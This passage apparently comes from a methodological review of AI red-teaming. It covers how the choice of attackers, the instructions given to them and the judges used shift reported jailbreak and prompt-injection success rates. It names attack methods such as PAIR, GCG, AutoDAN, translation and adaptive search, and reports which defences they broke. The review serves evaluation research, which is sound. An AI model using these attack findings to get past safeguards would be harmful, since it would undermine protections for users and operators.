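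These shares aren't comparable, because they depend on how hard the challenges were and how many people signed up out of curiosity. But they show that the number of testers is a poor measure of effort, since only 50 of a model's 500 testers may have seriously attacked it.

### The busiest attackers and the best ones

When a group attacks a model, the share of attempts that succeed depends mainly on the members who make the most attempts, while the share of goals achieved depends mainly on the most skilled members. If, hypothetically, experts succeed on 20% of attempts and beginners on 1%, the group's success rate by attempts falls as beginners make a larger share of the attempts.

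| Share of attempts made by experts | Success rate by attempts |
|---|---|
| 88% | 17.7% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 2.9% |

The measured rate falls by five-sixths from the top row to the bottom, although neither the model nor any attacker's ability has changed. The rate by goals would barely change as long as the experts still made many attempts at every goal.

Something like this may have happened in a competition that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran with over 500 participants. They set the same task with and without each defence, and participants didn't know whether a defence was present. With PromptGuard, a filter that looks for prompt injections, the attack success rate was higher for five of the six models, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

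Attacks probably succeeded more often against the version with the filter because different people tried the two versions, or because they used their attempts differently. A filter that only blocks attacks can't make the same attacks succeed more often. The scoring also gave people a reason to keep going after a success, because shorter attacks earned more points and the shortest on each challenge won $200. Anyone who refined a working attack would have added many easy successes to the count.

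Rankings of models may be less sensitive to which attackers take part. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, each participant saw the models under random false names, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. The ranking stayed largely stable throughout the competition, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. The number of attackers per model therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, although some models could still have faced more skilled attackers than others.

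Attackers also learn during a competition. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then the participants had practised on other models and could reuse attacks that had worked.

Comparing results between competitions is even riskier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Each round can attract different participants. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a $300,000 challenge and a design meant to open red teaming to people of all backgrounds (*Latest News*). If attack success rates fall after such a change, the cause may be safer models or less experienced participants.

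### People against software

Nasr and colleagues also compared human attackers with an automated one on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The automated attack used one language model to propose new versions of earlier attempts and another to score how close each came to succeeding, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
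| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

Whether people beat software depends on which people are counted. The best participant led the software by only about two scenarios, and the two others who tried every scenario did worse than the software. The perfect score belongs to a group of hundreds, which was credited with a scenario if any member succeeded. Extra people raise the rate by goals just as extra attempts do, so a group of weak attackers can outperform one strong attacker. If 100 people each had an independent 3% chance on a scenario, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

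The software ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect restarts would help it significantly. They also note that participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, while the software followed the same procedure each time.

Mulla and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on Crucible. Users who automated some or all of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% for users who relied entirely on automation and 63.1% for those who combined the two methods. Manual attackers were sometimes faster when they succeeded.

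This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because users chose their own methods. Someone who writes a program to attack a challenge is probably more skilled and more determined than someone who types three messages and leaves. The researchers also had to infer the method from the logs. One of their rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual, so the manual group included people who gave up early.

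A fairer test would assign testers at random to work with or without automation, but it would still need a common limit on effort. Allowing the same number of attempts favours people, who can think for an hour between tries, while allowing the same amount of time favours software, which can make hundreds of tries in an hour. Nasr and colleagues raise this problem and don't claim to have solved it.

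### Old attacks and new ones

Automated tests also differ, above all in whether the attacks are adapted to the target. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, demonstrated this in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested agents built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent reads emails, files and other data that may contain prompt injections.

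The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for it, using a random selection of tasks from one simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

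The held-back tasks rule out the possibility that the attacks worked only on the examples used to develop them. Picking the strongest of several attacks raises a rate somewhat, but it raised both figures and couldn't explain a gap of 70 points. The 11% was also a sound measurement, but another team could rerun the old attacks, get about 11% again, and still greatly underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

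Nasr and colleagues found similar gaps when they ran one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and their own automated search on four models without added defences:

| Model | Fixed attack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. The training seems to have removed most of the risk from the fixed attack, whose success rate drops from 35% to 5%, but it made almost no difference against the search. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against the majority. They chose the attack they thought most likely to break each defence and gave it plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can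 fail, but not how often an attacker with modest resources would succeed.

The origin of an attack affects the result as well. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and ran all of them on every model that could take them. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust model, with a success rate of 2.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the most vulnerable in the competition, now did better than two others:

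| Model | Success rate with the collected attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Only 44 of the collected attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.5, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 were unusually powerful, with success rates between 44% and 81% on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL almost never worked on Opus 4.5. A test set built only from attacks on weak models would make Opus 4.5 look nearly invulnerable, and every team that reran the set would get the same result.

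CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that, particularly when a model already resists known attacks, competitions give a better idea of how it will stand up to real adversaries, who keep adapting.

### What the instructions change

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the instructions that tell attackers what to look for matter. They first reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming efforts, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions and the exercises around them differed. Some concern the instructions, such as their length, how precisely they name a risk, and whether they include examples or define harm. Others concern the exercise, such as the testers' expertise, their incentives and the time they have.

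Instructions to attackers differed greatly, and their length ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. In its 2022 study, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", gave them no worked examples and relied on their judgement. In other exercises, the instructions named a particular risk and divided it into subcategories.

Feffer and colleagues then tested some of these differences in a simulation. They took five real instruction texts, written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three types of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions.

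For each of the 45 versions, the attacker model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks and refined them with PAIR, the method of repeated rewriting that Boreiko and colleagues also tested. The attacks went to five open models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, or 20,812 after excluding faulty responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may draw attention to the harm and trigger a refusal.

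Medium-length instructions did worst, at 14.9%, compared with 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. It's unclear whether long instructions work better than short ones, because short ones did better once the analysis adjusted for the other differences.

The effect of detail depended on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | General type named | Subtype named | Specific harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
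| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

A team would conclude that vague instructions work best if it asked only about physical harm, but that very specific ones work best if it asked only about psychological harm.

Feffer and colleagues compared these influences with the choice of target by fitting a statistical model of the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). The model estimated how much the odds typically shift from one target, type of harm or template to another. The last column applies each shift to a success rate of 17%, close to the average in the experiment.

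| What changes | Typical change in the odds | A rate of 17% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | × 1.31 | 21% |
| Type of harm | × 1.24 | 20% |
| Instruction template | × 1.16 | 19% |

The figure for templates excludes variation that the model had already attributed to examples, definitions and the other measured properties. Feffer and colleagues conclude that choices in the instructions account for nearly as much variation as the choice of target. However, much of the variation from instructions comes from the type of harm, which is more a choice of goal than of wording.

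How much wording matters relative to the target also depends on which models are compared. With a typical shift of 1.31, the odds of a successful attack would differ by a factor of about two between the most and least vulnerable of five models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the odds differed by a factor of about 18. Wording would probably matter much less if the models compared were that different.

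### Five templates behind 20,812 attacks

The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Feffer and colleagues recorded which of the five templates already had examples, rather than adding or removing examples themselves. The published averages imply that two templates had examples and three didn't. The same split applies to definitions. The templates also differed in many other ways, any of which could have produced the gap in results.

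Comparing only five templates can establish little. Two of the five include examples, and there are ten ways to choose two templates out of five, so even if those two had the highest success rates, this would happen by chance one time in ten. Feffer and colleagues report a probability below one in a thousand, but that comes from an analysis of individual attacks. Their model includes a term for differences between templates, though five templates are too few to estimate such differences well. They acknowledge that the results for examples and definitions may partly reflect other features of the templates.

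About 460 usable attacks came from each of the 45 versions, and attacks that share an instruction are also likely to resemble one another. The statistical model has no term for the individual version, so it probably overstates how precisely the experiment measured the effects of length and detail.

Feffer and colleagues set the level of detail themselves, so their results on detail are experimental. But at the most detailed level, they used only one example for each type of harm. For physical harm, the example was a toxin that models have strong safeguards against. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate fell from 13.9% with the general instruction to 5.3% when the instruction named the toxin. Naming a less notorious physical harm might not have had the same effect.

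All the attackers were language models, so the results may not carry over to people, who can ask what an instruction means or ignore it when they notice something more promising. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with human participants. One judge scored every response, so if it was more lenient about one type of harm, the resulting difference in scores would look like an effect of the instructions.

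They repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker, and separately as a target, and found the same main patterns. This makes it less likely that GLM-4.7-Flash was an unusual attacker. The repeat experiments don't separate the effect of examples from that of the templates' other features, because the second attacker started from the same five templates. A stronger test would take many templates and produce two versions of each, identical except for the examples.

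### Expertise, background and language

Human testers differ in expertise as well as persistence. Some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed stated no expertise requirement, while others recruited licensed professionals or security practitioners. Their simulation held expertise fixed, so it can't show what difference expertise makes.

Competition scores don't isolate expertise either. A high score may come from years of security work, an early good idea, or 4,800 attempts. To measure the effect of background, an organiser would have to give people from different backgrounds the same goals, tools and hours. The number of people would then limit the precision of the estimate, as the number of templates did in the instruction study, even if each person made 1,000 attempts.

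When Ford and colleagues had native speakers translate attacks from English into Mexican Spanish, the most vulnerable model changed. A team that works only in English could therefore repeat its test faithfully and never learn that the ranking differs in Spanish. Fluent speakers can also write attacks from scratch in their own language, which may reveal weaknesses that translations miss.

### Matching the attackers to the claim

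To compare models, a team should keep the attacker the same. If the attacker is software, that means running the same version with the same instructions and budget on every model, and restarting it each time. The attacks themselves can differ, because an adaptive attacker can follow one procedure on every model and still find each model's particular weaknesses.

Human testers improve with practice, so the order in which they attack models matters. If ten testers all attack Model A before Model B, B faces more experienced attackers. Having five start with each model spreads the practice evenly, and hiding the models' names prevents testers from spending more effort on the one they expect to break.

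To learn how far a finding depends on the attacker, a team has to vary the attacker and publish the results separately. The order of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 reversed between Anthropic's tests with two versions of Shade, so averaging the results would have been misleading. When hours are limited, using more attackers leaves less time for each. An organiser with 100 hours can give them all to one expert or give ten people ten hours each. The first plan is more likely to find an attack that takes weeks to develop, and the second gives a much better idea of how results differ between people.

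Other teams can judge or repeat the choice of attackers only if they know who the attackers were and on what terms they worked. Hours and attempts per person are more useful than a headcount, and so is the share of successes that came from the few most productive testers. Payment matters because people pursue whatever earns the prize, such as the most successes or the shortest attack.

Attackers' access can matter as much as their skill. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed saw the whole conversation before they wrote an attack and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked for the providers' extra filters to be turned off. The researchers therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind, since most real attackers know less.

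Feffer and colleagues want teams to publish their instructions too. Where the exact wording would help attackers, they suggest describing the instructions along their thirteen dimensions. Readers could then at least tell whether two teams had asked their testers to look for the same thing.

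## Judging whether an attack succeeded

Two teams can collect the same responses and still publish different success rates if they use different judges. Judges differ in their criteria for success and in how often they make mistakes.

### What each kind of judge counts

Red teams use four main kinds of judge:

| Judge | What counts as a success | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | The response contains no phrase from a list, such as "I cannot" | Counting gibberish or an off-topic reply |
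| Trained classifier | A model trained on labelled examples gives the response a high enough score | Misclassifying styles of response that its training data lacked |
| Prompted model | A general language model with written criteria returns a verdict of success | Counting a response that only looks useful |
| Human | A person decides that the response meets the criteria | Applying the criteria differently from the next person |

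These tests can produce opposite results for the same response. If a model writes "I cannot recommend this" and then gives full instructions, the keyword rule counts this as a refusal, while a person would probably count it as a successful attack.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), by Souly and colleagues, introduced a set of written criteria that later studies have adopted. The judge first decides whether the response refuses the request, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1:

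Score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

In this formula, r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the specificity rating, and c is the convincingness rating. A response rated 4 and 3 scores 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625. If a team counts scores above 0.5 as successes, that response passes, but one rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails. A response with no relevant or specific information counts as a refusal. The criteria don't cover whether the information is correct, so convincing but useless instructions can still score highly.

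A judge's accuracy depends on its criteria as well as on the model that applies them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six judges on the same underlying model and compared their verdicts with human labels. StrongREJECT and JADES, the two judges that split the decision into parts, agreed most with the human labels. The judges did worse on a dataset without refusals, where every response was harder to judge.

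### One set of attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 AdvBench requests. They judged success with refusal keywords, with a classifier from Huang and colleagues, and with Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT criteria. Each percentage below is a share of 150 cases, 50 from each model.

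| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model revises the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target rephrases the request) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (a science-fiction story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
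| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. Many of its apparent successes were responses that only translated the request back into English.

No judge is always the strictest. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B found 56. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one can't tell from such a disagreement which judge is wrong, or whether the two define success differently. Finding out would take independent labels for each response.

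The judges also differed in how they treated several responses to one goal. Under the keyword rule, an attack succeeded if any response contained no refusal. The classifier judged only one response, chosen by another model. For Qwen3-30B, the highest score counted. Qwen3-30B had also written the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it wasn't an independent judge of those two attacks.

Even with the same judge, which attack scored higher depended on how many attempts each was allowed. On Vicuna, under the StrongREJECT criteria, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception 32%. Rewriting had run five searches with up to five revisions each, while DeepInception had one response per goal. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The limit also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the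 experiment can't separate the effect of fewer starting points from that of fewer responses.

In another test, the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times, without any attack, at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none had succeeded under any judge. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. One researcher read the responses and estimated the rate at about 42%, by personal judgement. Llama 2 therefore probably gave some harmful answers, but the keyword rule also counted incoherent text that merely contained words from the request.

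The more attempts an attacker makes at a goal, the more likely a judge is to mark at least one failure as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, and its errors are independent. Even if every attempt had failed, it would credit the attacker with 39.5% of goals at 50 attempts per goal, and 63% at 100. A judge that looks accurate on single responses can therefore be far too lenient for measuring ASR over 50 or 100 attempts.

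Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of these differences is statistically significant. They ran the full experiment only once, and nobody had checked their version of the StrongREJECT judge against human labels. That caution matters for close results, such as DeepInception's 37.3% and AutoDAN's 36.7%, but chance can't plausibly explain a 93-point gap between two judges.

### Replacing the judge in a scanner

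*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges in Garak, an open-source scanner that sends large sets of prepared attacks to a model and reports a success rate for each category. Fixed rules, such as keyword searches, make up 82% of Garak's built-in judges. The study ran 25 attack categories against three models, then had another model, Grok-4.1, judge the same responses.

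The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of those. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97%. Two judges guessing at random would disagree about half the time, so 97% suggests that the two sets of verdicts were based on nearly opposite definitions of success.

Two judges can disagree often and still report the same attack success rate (ASR). Suppose they disagree on 40 of 100 responses. If each judge marks 20 of those 40 as successful attacks, their ASRs are equal. If one judge marks all 40 as successful, their ASRs differ by 40 percentage points.

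Erez and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy by how often it agreed with a third model, GPT-5.2. Across the 22 categories, Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89% of responses, and Garak's own judges agreed with it on 72%. The gap was widest for attacks such as requests for malware, where Garak's judge agreed 21% of the time and Grok-4.1 95%. But Garak's judges did better in four categories, and overall accuracy was highest when the researchers replaced them with Grok-4.1 in only 17 of the 22.

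According to the paper's summary, reported success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction. This is a calculated limit, not an observed change. If Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagree on 33% of responses, the success rates based on their judgments can't differ by more than 33 points, and they differ by less if some of the disagreements cancel out. On controversial topics, the two models agreed on only 59.5% of responses, so the rates could differ by up to about 40 points.

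Nearly all the reference labels came from GPT-5.2. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, but the sample had only about eight responses per category. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 may also make the same mistakes, which this method would count as correct. The 72% and 89% figures therefore depend on the quality of the reference labels, though the disagreement between Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 does not.

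### Human labels on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with human labels. The researchers attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected about 6,600 human labels on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 or more as harmful. They tested the judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Many results were close to that. For example, the HarmBench judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

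These results apply only to responses that a trained version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, because the researchers sent only those to people to save labour. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong. If a judge correctly labels all 900 obvious refusals in a set of 1,000 responses and 57 of the other 100, its accuracy is 57% on the hard cases but 95.7% overall.

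Accuracy on flagged responses still matters a great deal, because every success a team reports is a response its judge flagged. According to the paper, people rated 1,437 of the responses flagged by StrongREJECT harmful and 5,205 harmless, but it gives these shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are probably right, since the paper also notes that higher ratings were rarer. If so, only 22% of the flagged responses were harmful.

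Some of the paper's other figures conflict too. It gives the total number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but only 6,642 is the sum of the two batches. It mentions four attacks but describes five, and it reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. None of these discrepancies affects the main finding.

The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

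This correction can only lower a rate, because it removes false alarms without adding the successes that the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses and people confirm 22, for a corrected rate of 2.2%. If they also check a random 100 of the 900 unflagged responses and find one success, the judge probably missed about nine in total, so a better estimate is 3.1%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't estimate the missed successes because nobody labelled the unflagged responses.

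When a goal has several flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the precision for a single response. If each of ten flagged responses has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

Automated judges can also undercount successful attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a person found 494 successful attacks in a sample of 618 responses weighted towards hard cases, while the automated judge found 402. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, GPT-4o-mini as the judge caught 60% of the successful attacks that human raters identified.

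### How judge errors change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of these errors in a formula. Let α be the share of responses that really are successes. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. Real successes make up α of the responses, and the judge accepts TPR × α of the total from them. Failures make up the other 1 − α, and it wrongly accepts FPR × (1 − α). The rate that the team should expect to report is the sum:

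Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, however. For 100 responses from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes that the judge accepts | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
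| Failures that the judge accepts | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Model B looks 14 points more vulnerable. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is 80% for both models.

Chouldechova and colleagues give several reasons to expect such differences in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model-based judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. A judge's errors can also differ between attacks, for instance if one attack tends to produce garbled responses that the judge mistakes for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors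 separately for each model and attack.

### Correcting for the errors

If a team knows the TPR and FPR, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For Model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, and for Model B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, so the apparent difference disappears. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

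The correction works badly when the judge is little better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes a TPR above the FPR. The formula divides by the difference between the two, so it is undefined when they are equal and magnifies small errors when they are close. A judge that is right on 57% of a balanced set has a TPR only 0.14 above its FPR, so an error of one point in the measured ASR moves the corrected rate by about seven points.

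The correction can also fail when a team uses error rates measured on a different model. If the team measured the judge only on Model A and used those rates for both models, Model B's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.73, and the false gap between the models would grow from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case with biology exam questions, where one judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.53 for one model's answers but only 0.18 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

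The correction can even produce an impossible answer, as it does with figures from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that their judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With an FPR of 37.9%, even a perfectly safe set of models should appear to fail 37.9% of the time, but the eight models in the benchmark failed only 18.65% of the time under attack. The formula gives:

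α = (0.1865 − 0.379) ÷ (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.42

A negative success rate means the error rates don't apply to the benchmark's responses. Maple and colleagues measured them on 859 responses from 12 models, using a somewhat different set of attacks. If those responses included fewer plain refusals than the benchmark's, the measured false positive rate would be too high for the benchmark. They warn against treating their unsafe-response rates as precise and rely on grades relative to a reference model, though they acknowledge that the judge's errors may not cancel out in those comparisons.

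A result of zero successful attacks needs particular care. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that detected only about a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with customer-facing agents. If a judge has a one-in-five chance of detecting each successful attack, independently of the others, there is an 11% chance that it will miss all of ten successful attacks. Without human labels, a reader can't tell whether the attacks failed or the judge missed them.

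To use the correction safely, a team needs human labels for each model and attack it compares, including labels for some responses that the judge didn't flag. This takes a lot of labelling when successes are rare. If the true success rate is 2%, a random sample of 500 responses would contain only about ten successes from which to estimate the TPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a way to divide the labelling that narrows the uncertainty. In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ was more stable with weak judges. It estimates the success rate from a human-labelled sample of the model's own responses, then refines that estimate using the judge's verdicts on the rest.

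### How far people agree

All these corrections treat human labels as correct, but human raters also disagree with each other. A judge will seem to raise more false alarms when compared with a rater who is strict about what counts as a successful attack than with a lenient one.

Raw agreement between two raters can be misleading, because they will often agree by chance when most responses fail. Researchers therefore report *kappa*, which *JailMeter* (2026), a study of jailbreak judges, defines as:

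κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of responses, and each marks half of them as successes. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If each marks 10% as successes, chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44.

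In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, the judge Llama Guard agreed with people on 77.2% of responses from a DeepSeek model and 77.9% of those from a Gemini model. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much further apart, at 0.145 and 0.526, because chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement for the DeepSeek model and 53% for the Gemini model.

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) had red teamers rate the success of their own attacks, and warns that these ratings are subjective and noisy. Several later studies report high agreement between raters. Three raters reached a kappa of 0.86 on 100 responses in *JailMeter*, and three reached 0.85 on prompt injections in *INFUSE*, where raters judged whether the agent had carried out a particular instruction. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*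 (2026), kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. The perfect scores for refusals are weaker evidence of agreement, because software had flagged the refusals before people checked them.

Raters applying the same criteria can also agree on the verdict but disagree on the reasons. Nine raters labelled 40 responses for the MLCommons benchmark. Their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it presented the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. The other 819 responses then had only one rater each, so the judge's measured error rates depend heavily on individual opinions.

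When people disagree as much with one another as with an automated judge, the task may be ambiguous. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models abandon a position when a user attacks it. On 30 responses, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395 and with the judge at 0.405 and 0.469. Most of the disagreement was over cases where the model partly gave up its position, so clearer rules for borderline cases might have helped more than a better judge model.

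These figures also depend on how researchers choose and review responses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the automated judge gave five verdicts on each response. Where those verdicts split, its final label agreed with a person's no better than chance (kappa 0.01). The same person later relabelled 124 responses and gave the same label 93% of the time (kappa 0.80), so inconsistent human labels probably don't explain the low agreement.

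*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between two raters, and 89.0% agreement between a panel of three automated judges and the human labels on 600 responses. But the researchers calculated the 89.0% after rechecking only the cases where the panel and the human labels disagreed. This recheck can turn disagreements into agreements, but it can't find responses that the panel and the humans both got wrong. Also rechecking a random sample of the agreements would have shown how common these shared errors were.

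The order in which raters read the material can also influence them. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI's graders score the harmfulness of a request before they see the response, because a harmless response can make the request look innocent and a dangerous one can make the same request look malicious. The graders then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, which keeps disagreements about the request separate from disagreements about the response.

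## Comparing the findings of independent teams

When two teams publish different success rates for attacks on the same model, the cause may be differences in their goals, attackers, budgets or judges. The model's access to tools can also make a significant difference, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Measuring how much comparable teams differ would require giving several of them the same model and brief, and nobody appears to have published such a controlled study.

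### What a many-teams study would need

Other fields have run such studies. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) describes one in which 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

The referee teams all analysed the same dataset, whereas red teams generate their own data by attacking models, so an organiser would have to standardise more in advance. Suppose 29 teams each estimate how often an attacker with 40 hours can get each of two models to fulfil a defined kind of request. Every team would need the same copies of both models, with the safeguards frozen until the last team finished, and the same access and computing budget. About half the teams would start with one model and the rest with the other. They would choose their own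 attacks and submit complete logs before seeing any other team's results.

This would measure the spread between teams but not explain it. Each team could also test a common list of goals alongside its own, which would show how much its choice of goals matters. A panel could then judge every response again without knowing which team had obtained it, to separate out the effect of each team's judge. Any spread that remained on the common goals under the panel's verdicts would come from the attackers and from chance, and reruns within each team would show how much came from chance.

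The organiser should also ask teams to record small decisions, such as whether an error message counts as a refusal. Cui and Alexander quote an earlier study of many analysts, which traced many differences to data-preparation choices that a publication would probably not mention.

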